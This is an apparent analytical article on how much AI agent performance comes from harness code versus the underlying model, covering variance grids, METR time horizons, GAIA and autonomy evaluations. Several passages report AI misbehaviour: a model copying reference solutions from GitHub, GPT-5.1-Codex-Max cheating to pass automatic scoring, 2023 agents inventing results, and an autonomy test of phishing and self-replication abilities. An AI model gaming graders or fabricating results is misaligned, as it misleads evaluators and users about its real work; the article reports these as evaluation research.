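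The results of Lin and colleagues don't settle the matter either. Their finished harness raised the scores of three other model families by 5.1 to 10.1 points, but on the same Terminal-Bench tasks used to develop it. On SWE-bench Verified, which wasn't used in the search, it scored 75.6%, compared with 75.2% for the original harness, a difference of two problems out of 500. The clearer benefit there was that it used 12% fewer tokens.

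Revising the harness helped much more in unfamiliar games. In ARC-AGI-3, an agent has to discover the rules of a small visual world by acting in it. Wang and colleagues let models rewrite their tools, memory and instructions while playing, which raised Claude Opus 4.8's score from 43.3 to 77.5 points and GPT-5.6 Terra's from 21.1 to 38.2. Some of the tools the models wrote compared successive images of the game. In these runs, the model did most of the work of adapting the harness, and the user paid for it as a running cost.

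### Compute-equivalent gain

Davidson and colleagues proposed measuring improvements like these by how much more training compute would produce the same improvement. Suppose a model trained with compute *C* scores 50% on a benchmark, and a better harness raises the score to 60%. If the same kind of model would need training compute *C′* to score 60% without the new harness, the compute-equivalent gain is *C′*/*C*. A gain of 5 means the harness improved the score as much as using five times the training compute would have.

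Davidson and colleagues use Language Agent Tree Search (LATS) as their example for agents. LATS is a harness that explores several approaches to a problem, tests them and returns to the promising ones. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, GPT-3.5 with LATS did better than GPT-4 with a simple prompt containing a few examples. Davidson and colleagues estimated that GPT-4 had taken about ten times as much training compute as GPT-3.5, so LATS improved GPT-3.5's results by more than a tenfold increase in training compute would have. The estimate is rough because OpenAI had not disclosed the compute used for either model.

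LATS also made each problem about 80 times as expensive to run, since it produced five candidates at each of up to eight levels and called the model twice for each candidate. Whether it costs less than training a larger model depends on how much people use the system. Suppose training the larger model costs an extra $36 million, a call to the small model costs 1 cent and a call to the large one costs 10 cents. The small model with LATS then costs 80 cents per problem, 70 cents more than the large model. At those prices, LATS is cheaper overall until people have run about 51 million problems.

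Often no larger model has a matching score, so the calculation needs an assumed curve relating scores to training compute. On the HotpotQA questions, GPT-4 scored 15 points more than GPT-3.5 with a plain prompt, and LATS scored 39 points more than ReAct. If every tenfold increase in training compute adds 15 points, 39 points correspond to 10^(39/15), or about 400 times the compute. Davidson and colleagues call this estimate very uncertain because two models are too few to establish a curve. The compute equivalent of even a modest improvement can also be huge if extra training does little for that benchmark.

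The calculation doesn't work for many agents. A model with no harness can't save its repair of `dates.py`, however much computing went into its training, so no value of *C′* gives the same result. Calling the gain infinite would imply that the one line of code that saves a file is worth more than all possible training.

Davidson and colleagues therefore suggest comparing agents with other agents. One could run a small and a large model in the same plain loop, then give the small one a better harness and measure how much of the performance gap closes. This would measure the value of LangChain's loop detector or its final checklist, but not of the first few lines of code that let the model act at all.

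## How much of the performance is due to the code and how much to the model

Comparing agents with other agents, as Davidson and colleagues suggest, means running several models in several harnesses and recording a score for every combination. The scores form a grid with a row for each model and a column for each harness. Differences along a row come from the harness, and differences down a column come from the model. A leaderboard with one score per model shows only one cell from each row, often from different columns.

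In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, Zhang and colleagues argue that the harness often matters more than the model when the models are about equally good and the tasks are long. To test this, they ran three models in three harnesses on 100 problems from SWE-bench Verified, twice for each combination. These are the average percentages solved:

| | Minimal harness | Improved harness | Full harness | Average |
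|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 | 58.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 | 59.0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 | 57.2 |
| Average | 53.2 | 58.0 | 63.2 | 58.1 |

The minimal harness adds every step to the context, passes on raw error messages and never retries a failed tool call. The improved harness summarises older steps, brings back the relevant ones, shortens the tool descriptions and retries after temporary failures. The full harness also checks the model's work at each step, detects repeated actions and can return to an earlier state.

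### Splitting the variance

Each score in the grid is the sum of four numbers: the overall average, a model effect, a harness effect and a remainder called the interaction. The model effect is the model's average minus the overall average, and the harness effect is calculated the same way. For GLM-5.1 in the full harness, the first three numbers are 58.11, 0.06 and 5.06, which add up to about 63.2. The actual score was 65.5, so the interaction is +2.3 points, which means GLM-5.1 gained more from the full harness than the models did on average.

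The variance of each kind of effect is the average of its squared values. It is about 0.6 squared percentage points for the model effects, 16.7 for the harness effects and 1.8 for the interactions. These add up to the total variance of the nine scores, about 19, so the harness accounts for 88% of the total, the model for 3% and the interaction for 9%.

The interaction term is also partly luck, since the same agent can solve a problem on one run and fail it on the next. This kind of luck contributed little, because the number of problems solved never differed by more than one between the two runs of a combination. A different choice of 100 problems could still have changed the scores in the grid.

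Zhang and colleagues report other figures for the same data. The variance across harnesses with the model held fixed averages 18.5, and the variance across models with the harness held fixed averages 2.4. Their headline result is the ratio of the two, 7.8. But Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026) prove in *MedicalHarness* that each average includes the whole interaction. The 18.5 is 16.7 plus an interaction of 1.8, and the 2.4 is 0.6 plus the same 1.8. Three quarters of the apparent variance between models is therefore interaction. Without the interaction, the harness variance is about 30 times the model variance.

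The interaction between model and harness is small here, but large enough to change the ranking. GPT-5.4 came first in the minimal harness, Kimi K2.6 in the improved one and GLM-5.1 in the full one, so any of the three could have topped a leaderboard, depending on the harness used. Some of these leads are tiny, though. In the improved harness, Kimi K2.6 led GPT-5.4 by half a percentage point, or one success in 200 attempts.

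### Why the harness dominates that grid

Zhang and colleagues chose three models with nearly the same score on a public coding leaderboard (45.4, 45.3 and 44.6). This suits their question about models of comparable ability, but it makes a small model effect very likely. If they had replaced Kimi K2.6 with a weak model that scored 25 points lower than Kimi K2.6 in every harness, the model variance would have risen from 0.6 to about 155, while the harness variance and the interaction would have stayed the same. The harness's share of the total variance would have fallen from 88% to 10%, even though the harnesses were just as useful as before.

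The result also depends on which harnesses are included. The minimal harness was a deliberately bare baseline that few developers would ship. Excluding it reduces the harness variance from 16.7 to 6.7, so it accounts for more than half of the harness effect. Among the remaining harnesses, the choice of harness still matters far more than the model, with a model variance of 0.3 and an interaction variance of 2.3.

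Even the full harness doesn't seem to have been especially good. GPT-5.4 solved 63.5% of the problems with it, but 75.2% of all 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified with the shell-only harness that Lin and colleagues started from. The grid's sample of 100 problems has about the same mix of difficulty as the full set. A limit of 50 steps, a cap of 4,096 tokens on each output and different reasoning settings may explain much of the gap. Still, the grid seems to measure how much a harness can lower a model's score below that of a plain loop, more than how much a sophisticated harness can raise it.

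The records of the runs fit the view that the code helped the models use abilities they already had. In the minimal harness, the models often found a plausible fix and then ran out of steps, lost track of relevant information or broke other tests. In the improved harness, they sometimes accepted a patch that fixed the target but broke something else, or treated a failed command as useful evidence. The full harness caught more of these mistakes.

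### Grids with other models and tasks

Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026) reach the opposite conclusion in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, based on a much larger experiment. They ran eight models on 6,627 tasks from 54 benchmarks, three times per task, at a cost of more than $300,000. Each model ran in Terminus-2, a general harness, and in its own company's product: Codex for OpenAI's models, Claude Code for Anthropic's and Gemini CLI for Google's. After allowing for the difficulty of each benchmark, the best and worst models were 0.451 apart on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.087 for the best and worst harnesses.

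The selection in this comparison is biased the other way. The models ranged from GPT-5-nano, a very small, cheap model, to Claude Opus 4.6, while all four harnesses were working systems that people use. There were also eight models and only four harnesses, but the range of eight random draws is on average only about 1.4 times as wide as the range of four from the same distribution, which is far too little to explain a fivefold difference.

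Shi and colleagues selected 82 hard tasks from the same pool, which they call Harbor-Index, and ran nine models on them. GPT-5.5 solved 28.0% in Codex and 19.5% in Terminus-2. Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro also did better in their own companies' harnesses than in Terminus-2. The other six models ran in Terminus-2 and Claude Code, and three of them solved one or two fewer tasks in Claude Code. A harness that improves one model's results may therefore not improve another's.

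*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) tested three open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, on 642 coding tasks using three harnesses. Mini-swe-agent provides only a shell, while Pi and OpenCode add tools for reading, searching and editing files. The paper reports that the model accounts for 2.7% of the variance, the harness for 0.3% and the interaction between the two for 0.4%.

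Those shares look tiny because they refer to single attempts, each of which either succeeds or fails. The task accounts for 32% of the variance in those outcomes, and variation between runs accounts for 65%. Averaging over the 642 tasks removes nearly all of the variation from these two sources. Across the nine average scores, the model accounts for 80% of the variance, the harness for 9% and the interaction between them for 11%. In both splits, the model effect is about nine times the harness effect.

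The same calculation on the published scores of each grid gives these variances, in squared percentage points:

| Grid | Model | Harness | Interaction and luck | Harness share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues: three similar models, three harnesses | 0.6 | 16.7 | 1.8 | 88% |
| The same without the minimal harness | 0.3 | 6.7 | 2.3 | 71% |
| Harbor-Index: nine models, Terminus-2 against a product harness | 45.8 | 0.4 | 2.9 | 1% |
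| SWE-Bench Pro V2: three models, three harnesses | 14.7 | 1.6 | 2.1 | 9% |

The 1% figure for Harbor-Index slightly understates the effect of harnesses. Codex raised GPT-5.5's score by 8.5 points, but the calculation averages that gain with the losses of models that did worse in Claude Code. It counts the differences in how a harness affects each model as interaction between model and harness, which the 1% excludes.

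SWE-Bench Pro V2 is limited in a different way, because most of its scores are too close to 100% to show how much a good harness would help with harder work. Two of the three models tested, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, solved between 95.6% and 97.7% of the tasks in every harness, so no harness could improve their scores much. The third, Inkling, had more room for improvement, and its score ranged from 84.1% in Pi to 91.6% in OpenCode.

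The harness had a clearer effect on token use, though the size of the effect depended on the model. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in Pi and 2.6 million in mini-swe-agent, with nearly the same success rate. GLM-5.3 used between 3.5 and 3.7 million in all three harnesses.

Wang, Zhao and Ding put five open-weight models into five harnesses, including Codex and Claude Code, and gave them 107 medical tasks such as calculating risk scores and resolving insurance denials in a web browser. They ran every combination three times and measured the variation between runs, which let them separate luck from the interaction between model and harness. Averaged over four kinds of task, the model accounted for 58% of the variance, the harness for 12%, the interaction for 12% and luck for 18%. Their grid is probably the fairest, since neither the models nor the harnesses were chosen to be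 alike, and all the harnesses were released products. But the models were medium-sized, and stronger ones might depend less on the harness.

### Product harnesses against plain loops

In February 2026 METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, examined the narrower question of whether a developer would get better results from a polished product than from a short script. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task that an agent completes half the time, with length defined as the time a skilled person would need. It usually uses simple harnesses of its own, and critics had suggested that Claude Code or Codex would produce much longer horizons.

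METR compared Claude Code with a plain ReAct loop, both running Claude Opus 4.5. It repeatedly resampled the results at random and recalculated both time horizons. Claude Code had the longer horizon in 50.7% of the resamples, almost an even split. With GPT-5, Codex beat METR's own Triframe harness in only 14.5% of the resamples. Neither difference was statistically significant.

METR checked whether the products had run out of tokens, but quadrupling Claude Code's budget to 32 million tokens barely changed the preliminary result. Some of the products' mistakes suggest that they were poorly matched to the test. GPT-5 in Codex ended many runs by offering further help, although there was no user. Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code once made a four-step plan, identified its solution as poor at the fourth step, and submitted it anyway.

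These failures point to the main limit of the comparison, which is that Claude Code and Codex are designed for users who check and correct the work, whereas METR's tasks run unattended. METR also tested GPT-5 rather than GPT-5-Codex, the version OpenAI trained for coding, which might have suited the harness better. The result is still strong evidence that a large engineering effort doesn't automatically make an agent more capable. It agrees with O'Connor's finding that GPT-5.4 did about as well in mini-swe-agent as in Codex at medium reasoning effort.

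But Claude Code did seem to help the same Claude Opus 4.5 on the original SWE-Bench Pro. Zhang and colleagues cite a leaderboard on which the model solved 45.9% of the tasks in SEAL, a standard harness, and 55.4% in Claude Code. The six best models in SEAL were within 4.9 points of each other, so changing the harness made more difference than switching from the sixth-best model to the best.

That leaderboard figure calls for caution, because Dan and colleagues later repaired or removed 480 of the benchmark's 731 tasks. They also found that one frontier model had copied reference solutions from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. When they blocked GitHub, it still solved only 237 of these. A harness with web access can raise a score by letting the model look up the answer. There is no evidence that this happened in the Claude Code runs, but anyone comparing harnesses has to rule it out.

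### One agent or several

Triframe gives some evidence on whether several agents do better than one. Before each action, an advisor subagent suggests a strategy, several actor subagents propose actions in parallel, and several raters compare the proposals. The harness carries out only the best-rated action.

In METR's preliminary measurements, GPT-5 appears to do better with Triframe and Claude Opus 4.5 with ReAct. If this holds up, Triframe's extra code helps one model and hurts the other. METR developed Triframe for OpenAI's o1-preview but considers it suited to reasoning models in general, so the difference isn't simply due to Triframe being built for one company's models.

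Zhang and colleagues also cite a comparison in which a smaller addition had a steadier effect. Adding WarpGrep, a subagent that only searches code, to an otherwise identical harness raised SWE-Bench Pro scores by 2.1 to 2.2 points, enough to reverse the order of MiniMax 2.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. WarpGrep handles a single task, while Triframe uses its extra calls to choose each action. Results for one design are therefore weak evidence about multi-agent systems in general.

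### Large gaps with the same model

The largest differences between harnesses on coding tasks come from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), which runs many models in more than one harness. On 50 SWE-bench problems, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 68% in SWE-agent, a harness for repairing code, and 34% in HAL's generalist harness. GPT-5 at medium reasoning effort solved 46% in SWE-agent and 12% in the generalist harness. For o4-mini, the gap was nearly 48 points.

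For the first two models, changing the harness changes the score by 34 points whichever model is used, and changing the model changes it by 22 points in either harness, so the two effects don't interact. The harness has the larger effect here, but one harness is specialised for this kind of task and the other has to handle many kinds. The comparison therefore shows how much a poorly suited harness can lower the score, and is less informative about the difference between two harnesses that a programmer would seriously consider for the job.

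*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) analysed all of HAL's published results, 29,923 runs on nine benchmarks, to estimate how well rankings would hold up with new tasks and new harnesses of the same general kind. On a scale from 0 to 1, the reliability of rankings of complete systems, meaning a particular model in a particular harness, was between 0.935 and 0.994, compared with between 0.148 and 0.841 for rankings of the models themselves.

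Testing on more tasks doesn't solve this problem. With unlimited tasks and *n* harnesses, the reliability of a model ranking approaches

*V*(model) / (*V*(model) + *V*(interaction) / *n*),

where *V* stands for variance. If the two variances are equal and each model runs in two harnesses, the limit is 1/(1 + 1/2), or 0.67. A third harness raises it to 0.75, but a million more tasks leave it where it is. In HAL's data, unlimited tasks would improve the reliability of model rankings by at most about 0.10.

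Hardy and colleagues could not tell whether models or harnesses differ more in overall strength, giving each possibility a probability of about 50%. But they estimated an 84% probability that harnesses differ more than models in which tasks they favour. Two harnesses can therefore have the same average score while solving rather different problems. Most of the nine benchmarks had only two harnesses, however, so the estimates for single benchmarks are very imprecise.

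Perhaps the most widely noticed gap comes from the ARC-AGI-3 games. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026), the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, reported that the model scored 62.7% in the foundation's Standard harness and 99.9% in its Provider Adapter harness on the same day.

The Standard harness is neutral between companies, and the foundation uses its scores to compare models. The Provider Adapter harness uses context-management features that OpenAI designed. The large effect makes sense here because an agent that learns a game's rules by experiment depends heavily on its record of earlier turns.

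The special harness added 37 points to the score of OpenAI's model, but the model reached 62.7% without it. The Next Web's headline (September 2026), *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, therefore goes too far. A score for one model also can't show whether another model would have done as well with the same features. A customer who can use OpenAI's features may care about the 99.9% reached with the harness, while someone comparing models from different companies needs the 62.7%.

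### What makes the harness matter

Wang, Zhao and Ding studied what causes such gaps. On their calculation and patient-history tasks, the harnesses differed mainly in whether the agent gave an answer. For one model, the share of runs with a usable answer varied by up to 54 percentage points between harnesses. On questions that an agent answered in every harness, the average scores usually differed by only 2 to 6 points. Much of the harness's effect thus came from whether the model answered before the run timed out or otherwise ended.

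The researchers then built their own harness and switched off one feature at a time. Without summaries, the growing history exceeded the limit they had set in 67 of 72 browser runs with Qwen3.6, and the model's success rate fell from 44% to 5%. On the short calculation tasks, switching off summaries made almost no difference. Summaries also rarely mattered in the released products, which produced them in only 2–5% of runs with the models' normal context windows.

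Removing the written plan lowered GPT-OSS-120B's success rate on the browser tasks by 18 points, to about zero. The model took a median of 63 turns without the plan, compared with 176.5 with it. Qwen3.6 did equally well on those tasks without a plan. A feature can greatly help a model that tends to give up early without helping one that persists.

Some harness features are counterproductive. To save context, a harness can hide its tools, so that the model has to find each one with a search function and call it through a second function. Qwen3.6 tended to find a tool and then call it directly by name, which the harness rejected. This happened in 95 of 96 calculation runs, and the model used three times as many tokens for the same result. Trivial faults can also affect scores. In Dan and colleagues' experiment, 13 attempts failed because Pi and OpenCode used a different version of a common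 program from the one the grader used.

In extreme cases, the harness can do the whole job. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) re-examined their own benchmark, in which an agent has to download records page by page, remove duplicates, retry after errors and submit the result. Kimi and Claude had both scored 97.5, but a script with no language model scored 96.8. The harness's code contained every important decision, and the models only filled in a few blanks.

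The scoring was also faulty. It checked only the form of the submission, so invented records would have scored the same as correct ones. The researchers then let the models make the decisions and compared the submissions with the true records. Claude Fable 5 scored 0.974 on a scale from 0 to 1, while Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-7B scored zero. Neither change alone produced a difference between the models' scores. If all models do equally well on a benchmark or in a product, their performance may therefore be due to the code around them.

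### Dividing the credit when a system needs both

The grids compare different models and different harnesses, but the 2023 remark was about how much of the useful work comes from the code itself. The natural way to find out is to remove the code and see how much performance drops.

Suppose a model alone solves 5% of a set of tasks, the code alone solves none, and together they solve 60%. Removing the code lowers the score by 55 points, so the code seems to account for more than nine tenths of the score. But removing the model lowers it by all 60 points, so the model seems to account for all of it. The two losses add up to 115 points, nearly twice the score of the whole system, because the 55 points that require both parts are counted twice. Attributing most of the score to the code is therefore consistent with attributing most of it to the model.

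The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, is a standard way in game theory to divide credit so that the shares add up to the total. It averages what each part contributes over every possible order of adding the parts. The model adds 5 points if it comes first and 60 if it comes after the code, so its average is 32.5 points. The code adds nothing if it comes first and 55 points if it comes after the model, so its average is 27.5.

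These numbers add up to 60, but they depend on giving equal weight to both orders, each of which describes a real sequence of events. The forum commenter of 2023 asked what a script would add to an existing model, which gives the code 55 points. In Harrison Chase's account of AutoGPT, the loop came first and needed a better model, which gives the model all 60.

The Shapley split is also less informative than it appears. If the task is to repair `dates.py` on disk, neither part scores anything alone, and the calculation gives 30 points to each. It would divide the points equally between any two parts that are useless without each other, however long the code took to write. In the benchmark where a script scored 96.8 without a model, there is little doubt that the code deserves most of the credit. If a model alone would score nothing there, the code gets about 97.2 of the 97.5 points and the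 model gets 0.3.

Measuring the effect of replacing a part is more useful than measuring the effect of removing it, because developers rarely choose between a harness and no harness. In the HAL example, moving from GPT-5 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 adds 22 points and moving from the generalist harness to SWE-agent adds 34, whichever change comes first, so dividing the total improvement between model and harness doesn't require averaging over the two orders.

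How much of a gain is credited to the model and how much to the code often depends on which is changed first. In the ARC-AGI-3 runs in which models could rewrite their own tools and instructions, rewriting multiplied the scores of both Claude Opus 4.8 and the weaker GPT-5.6 Terra by about 1.8, but it added twice as many points for Opus. Switching from Terra to Opus therefore added 22.2 points with the original harness and 39.3 with rewriting allowed. A developer who tried Opus only in the original harness would have missed more than 40% of the larger gain.

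## Performance on real work

The 2023 forum commenter admitted not knowing how well the system in the Twitter thread worked. Within months, researchers had tested agents of that generation and found that they could do simple tasks but failed at almost everything else. Current agents do far better, though their benchmark scores are still poor predictors of how well they do in an ordinary job.

### The agents of 2023

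*GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023) contains 466 questions that are tedious but not difficult for a person with a web browser. One question is how many patients a clinical trial on acne enrolled, according to a US government website. Each question has one short correct answer, and the questions are divided into three levels, mainly by how many steps and tools a person needs. The researchers tested GPT-4 without tools, AutoGPT running GPT-4, and GPT-4 with plugins that a person picked for each question.

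| | Level 1 (146 questions) | Level 2 (245) | Level 3 (75) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 9.1% | 2.6% | 0% |
| AutoGPT with GPT-4 | 14.4% | 0.4% | 0% |
| GPT-4 with hand-picked plugins | 30.3% | 9.7% | 0% |
| People | 93.9% | 91.8% | 87.3% |

AutoGPT answered about 22 questions correctly and GPT-4 alone about 20, so the loop added very little. AutoGPT was also slower than a person, taking 7.6 minutes for a Level 1 question compared with 6.8. Mialon and colleagues suspected the prompts and settings with which AutoGPT called GPT-4. If so, the harness was at fault. The plugin scores also suggest this, since GPT-4 got about 68 questions right when a person chose its tools, although choosing the right tools is part of the work.

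Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023) set longer tasks in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*. They worked at ARC Evals, now called METR, and wanted to know how close agents were to earning money, obtaining computers and copying themselves without help. They built four agents, three on versions of GPT-4 and one on Anthropic's Claude. All four ran a loop with access to a shell, and three could also browse the web and start subagents.

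Each agent attempted twelve tasks. Of the 48 runs, nine succeeded and three partly succeeded. All nine successes came from the four easiest tasks: finding a password in a file system, making a phone call through an online service, listing the BBC's most-read articles and looking up a number on Wikipedia. No agent completed any of the other eight, which included setting up a Bitcoin wallet and installing a language model on a rented server.

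In one run, the agent had to use a phishing email to get the Harvard password of a student who had consented to the test. It told a subagent to research the student but didn't mention Harvard, and the subagent researched somebody else with the same name. The agent then built an unconvincing fake login page from a written summary of the real one. Many of the individual steps were competent, but after more than a hundred actions the agent got stuck clicking the wrong element on a web host's sign-up page.

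One of the four agents got stuck in a repetitive loop in more than half of the tasks it didn't complete. Other runs failed because the model invented a result, such as the names and email addresses of a company's new employees, or wrongly attributed an error to its credentials. Subagents start with an empty context, and agents often failed to pass them information they needed, such as passwords. While testing a script meant to restart its own harness, one agent issued a command that would have killed the harness if the real one had been running on that machine.

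In these tests, the released version of GPT-4 completed a few more tasks than a pre-release version in nearly the same harness, possibly because OpenAI had fine-tuned it further or because it had a much larger context window.

GAIA scores rose quickly after 2023. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports that Claude Opus 4 answered 64.8% of the 165 public validation questions correctly for $666 in total, and the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered 64.2% correctly for $122. GPT-4.1 scored 49.7% in one harness and 50.3% in another. The answers to these questions are public, so some may be in the models' training data. Still, the rise from about 5% to 50% or more fits Harrison Chase's view that AutoGPT mainly lacked a good enough model, though both newer harnesses may also be better than AutoGPT's.

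### Time horizons

GAIA's questions take a person minutes to answer. Performance on longer work is usually measured by the time horizon, which METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports for success rates of 50% and 80%.

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, explain how METR calculates it. They collected 170 tasks. Of these, 66 take a software developer between one and 30 seconds, 97 take between a minute and 30 hours, and seven are eight-hour problems in machine learning research. Skilled professionals made more than 800 timed attempts to establish how long the tasks take. The researchers then ran each agent about eight times per task and fitted a curve to the results:

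success probability = σ(β × (ln *h* − ln *t*))

Here *t* is the time a human takes to do a task, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Each agent has its own fitted values of *h* and β. When *t* equals *h*, the probability of success is 50%, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. A large β means success drops steeply as tasks get longer.

For any higher success rate *p*, the horizon is shorter than the 50% horizon by a factor of (*p*/(1 − *p*))^(1/β). Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. If the factor is five, an agent with a 50% horizon of two hours has an 80% horizon of 24 minutes. The same curve gives it a 90% horizon of about nine minutes and a 99% horizon of about 35 seconds. Those last two figures are extrapolations, because Kwa and colleagues consider their data too limited for very high success rates.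 Even so, an agent that completes some two-hour tasks may still need supervision on ten-minute ones.

A 50% success rate also doesn't show whether a second attempt is worth making. As with voting, that depends on how much failures are tied to particular tasks. Different models tended to succeed at the same tasks, with an average correlation of about 0.73, which suggests that many failures are tied to the task.

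The 50% horizon grew from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in 2025, doubling about every seven months. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists METR's estimates for other models, including four minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6.

The kinds of failure changed as well. Kwa and colleagues found that 12 of 31 failed runs by a late-2023 version of GPT-4 came from repeating actions that had already failed, compared with only two of 32 failed runs by o1. But o1 gave up too early in 16 runs, compared with eight for GPT-4. The tasks o1 failed were harder, so the counts aren't strictly comparable.

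### Where the measurement gives out

METR estimates Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. To estimate a horizon, METR needs both tasks the agent solves and tasks it fails, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest ones available. METR (2026) had already enlarged the suite to 228 tasks and more than doubled the number that take eight hours or longer, but only to 31. METR considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable with this suite.

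Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, identified a different problem, with shorter tasks. METR's curve assumes that difficulty for a model rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a human takes. Fithian reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks without this assumption and found that two-minute tasks were nearly as hard for the models as 30-minute tasks. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The rise from GPT-4's four minutes to o1's 40 falls mostly within this easier range, so progress between those two models probably looks faster than it was.

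The estimates also depend on what METR counts as a success. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR measured a 50% horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 30 minutes. In some runs, the model cheated in a way that passed the automatic scoring, and METR counted the clear cases as failures. Counting them as successes would have raised the 50% horizon by about 40%, to 3 hours 50 minutes.

Errors in the tasks have the opposite effect and lower the estimate. Some tasks were ambiguous or required something the agent couldn't access, and leaving out seven of these raised the horizon to 3 hours 28 minutes. However, METR looked for faults only in tasks the model had failed, which can only raise the estimate, so the larger figure isn't necessarily the better estimate.

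The harness affects the estimate too. In a preliminary test on a somewhat different set of tasks, the same model had a horizon of less than an hour in OpenAI's Codex harness.

### Tasks with less certain answers

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that METR's benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace large numbers of knowledge workers. He relies partly on METR's own list of differences between its tasks and real ones. A program has to be able to score each task, which rules out much work that calls for judgement. The agent doesn't have to deal with other agents, it seldom has to conserve a scarce resource, and few tasks carry a penalty for mistakes.

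These differences are serious, but "almost nothing" is too strong. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 such factors, which they call messiness. Models did worse on messier tasks of the same length, as Witkin would expect, but they improved at a similar rate on messier and less messy tasks, with no sign of a plateau on the messier ones. These results don't show how agents do on work messier than anything in the suite. METR notes that agents able to solve hour-long programming problems have made catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine or organising a simple party.

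METR has since begun to test such work directly. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues presented an update that includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR had models design new evaluations of AI systems, and its staff considered none of these evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, however, on tasks that a program can check.

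A plausible cause is that reinforcement learning needs a reward that is quick to compute, such as whether code passes a test suite, and nobody has an equally quick test for whether a research question is worth asking. If this is the main cause, better harness code won't close the gap by itself, because a harness that reruns a draft until it passes also needs such a test.

AI companies have also begun to publish figures on their own employees' work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates how often coding agents complete its researchers' tasks without help. Between March and October 2026, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The kind of task mattered at least as much as its length. Agents succeeded in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved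 launching one, and 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models.

OpenAI is reporting on its own product, and outsiders can't check the estimates. Researchers also chose which tasks to hand over. The rise understates progress if they hand over harder tasks as agents improve, and overstates it if they learn to avoid tasks that agents tend to fail.

Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses data of this kind to argue that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what agents can do. He calculates that agents reach 80% success on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure already allows for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. He estimates that time horizons projected from benchmark scores are 41 times too long for Google's work and 33 times too long for OpenAI's.

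Part of that gap depends on whose time is counted. METR times skilled people who are new to the task. When Kwa and colleagues gave outside contractors issues from METR's own software, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it, and the agents performed about as well as the contractors' times predicted. If OpenAI's estimates refer to researchers who already know the code, this difference could shrink the factor of 33 to between two and seven. The horizons in Naam's comparison are also projections from a general capability index, since METR hasn't measured them. Naam is right that a company shouldn't read "12 hours" as a day and a half of an experienced employee's work. But a measurement that is wrong by a constant factor can still show the direction and speed of progress, and OpenAI's own success rate on the longer tasks nearly tripled in seven months.

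### A port and two research projects

Agents have also finished some projects far longer than their measured time horizons. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* mentions a web browser, a C compiler and a port of a very large game, each of which would take a person weeks or months. The results weren't perfect, but they were better than a simple reading of the time horizons would suggest.

The port of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, to the language Rust covered 535,496 lines and took 11 days, with about 50 workflows and one supervising engineer. That is about 48,700 lines a day. To read each line once, the engineer would have had to read 1.7 lines a second for eight hours a day, so programs and further model calls must have done most of the checking.

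Porting half a million lines of code is hard, but the task suits this arrangement unusually well. The old program completely specifies what the new one should do, so nobody has to work out what the customer wants. A harness can run both programs on the same input and compare the outputs. The work also divides into many pieces, and a failure in one piece shows where to make the repair.

In research there is no old program to compare with. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions of two unpublished machine learning papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A check with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers had much the same result. Two papers are a very small sample, and authors may judge a rival answer to their own question harshly. Still,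 the agents wrote code that ran and failed at some other part of the research.

Agents can sometimes fail to do research cost-effectively even when the results have a clear score. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a test based on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Since May 2024, contestants had cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR estimated that people spend about 16 hours on each further 1% improvement, which costs roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. It then let six models try to improve on a record from March 2026, with up to $10,000 each for computing and model calls.

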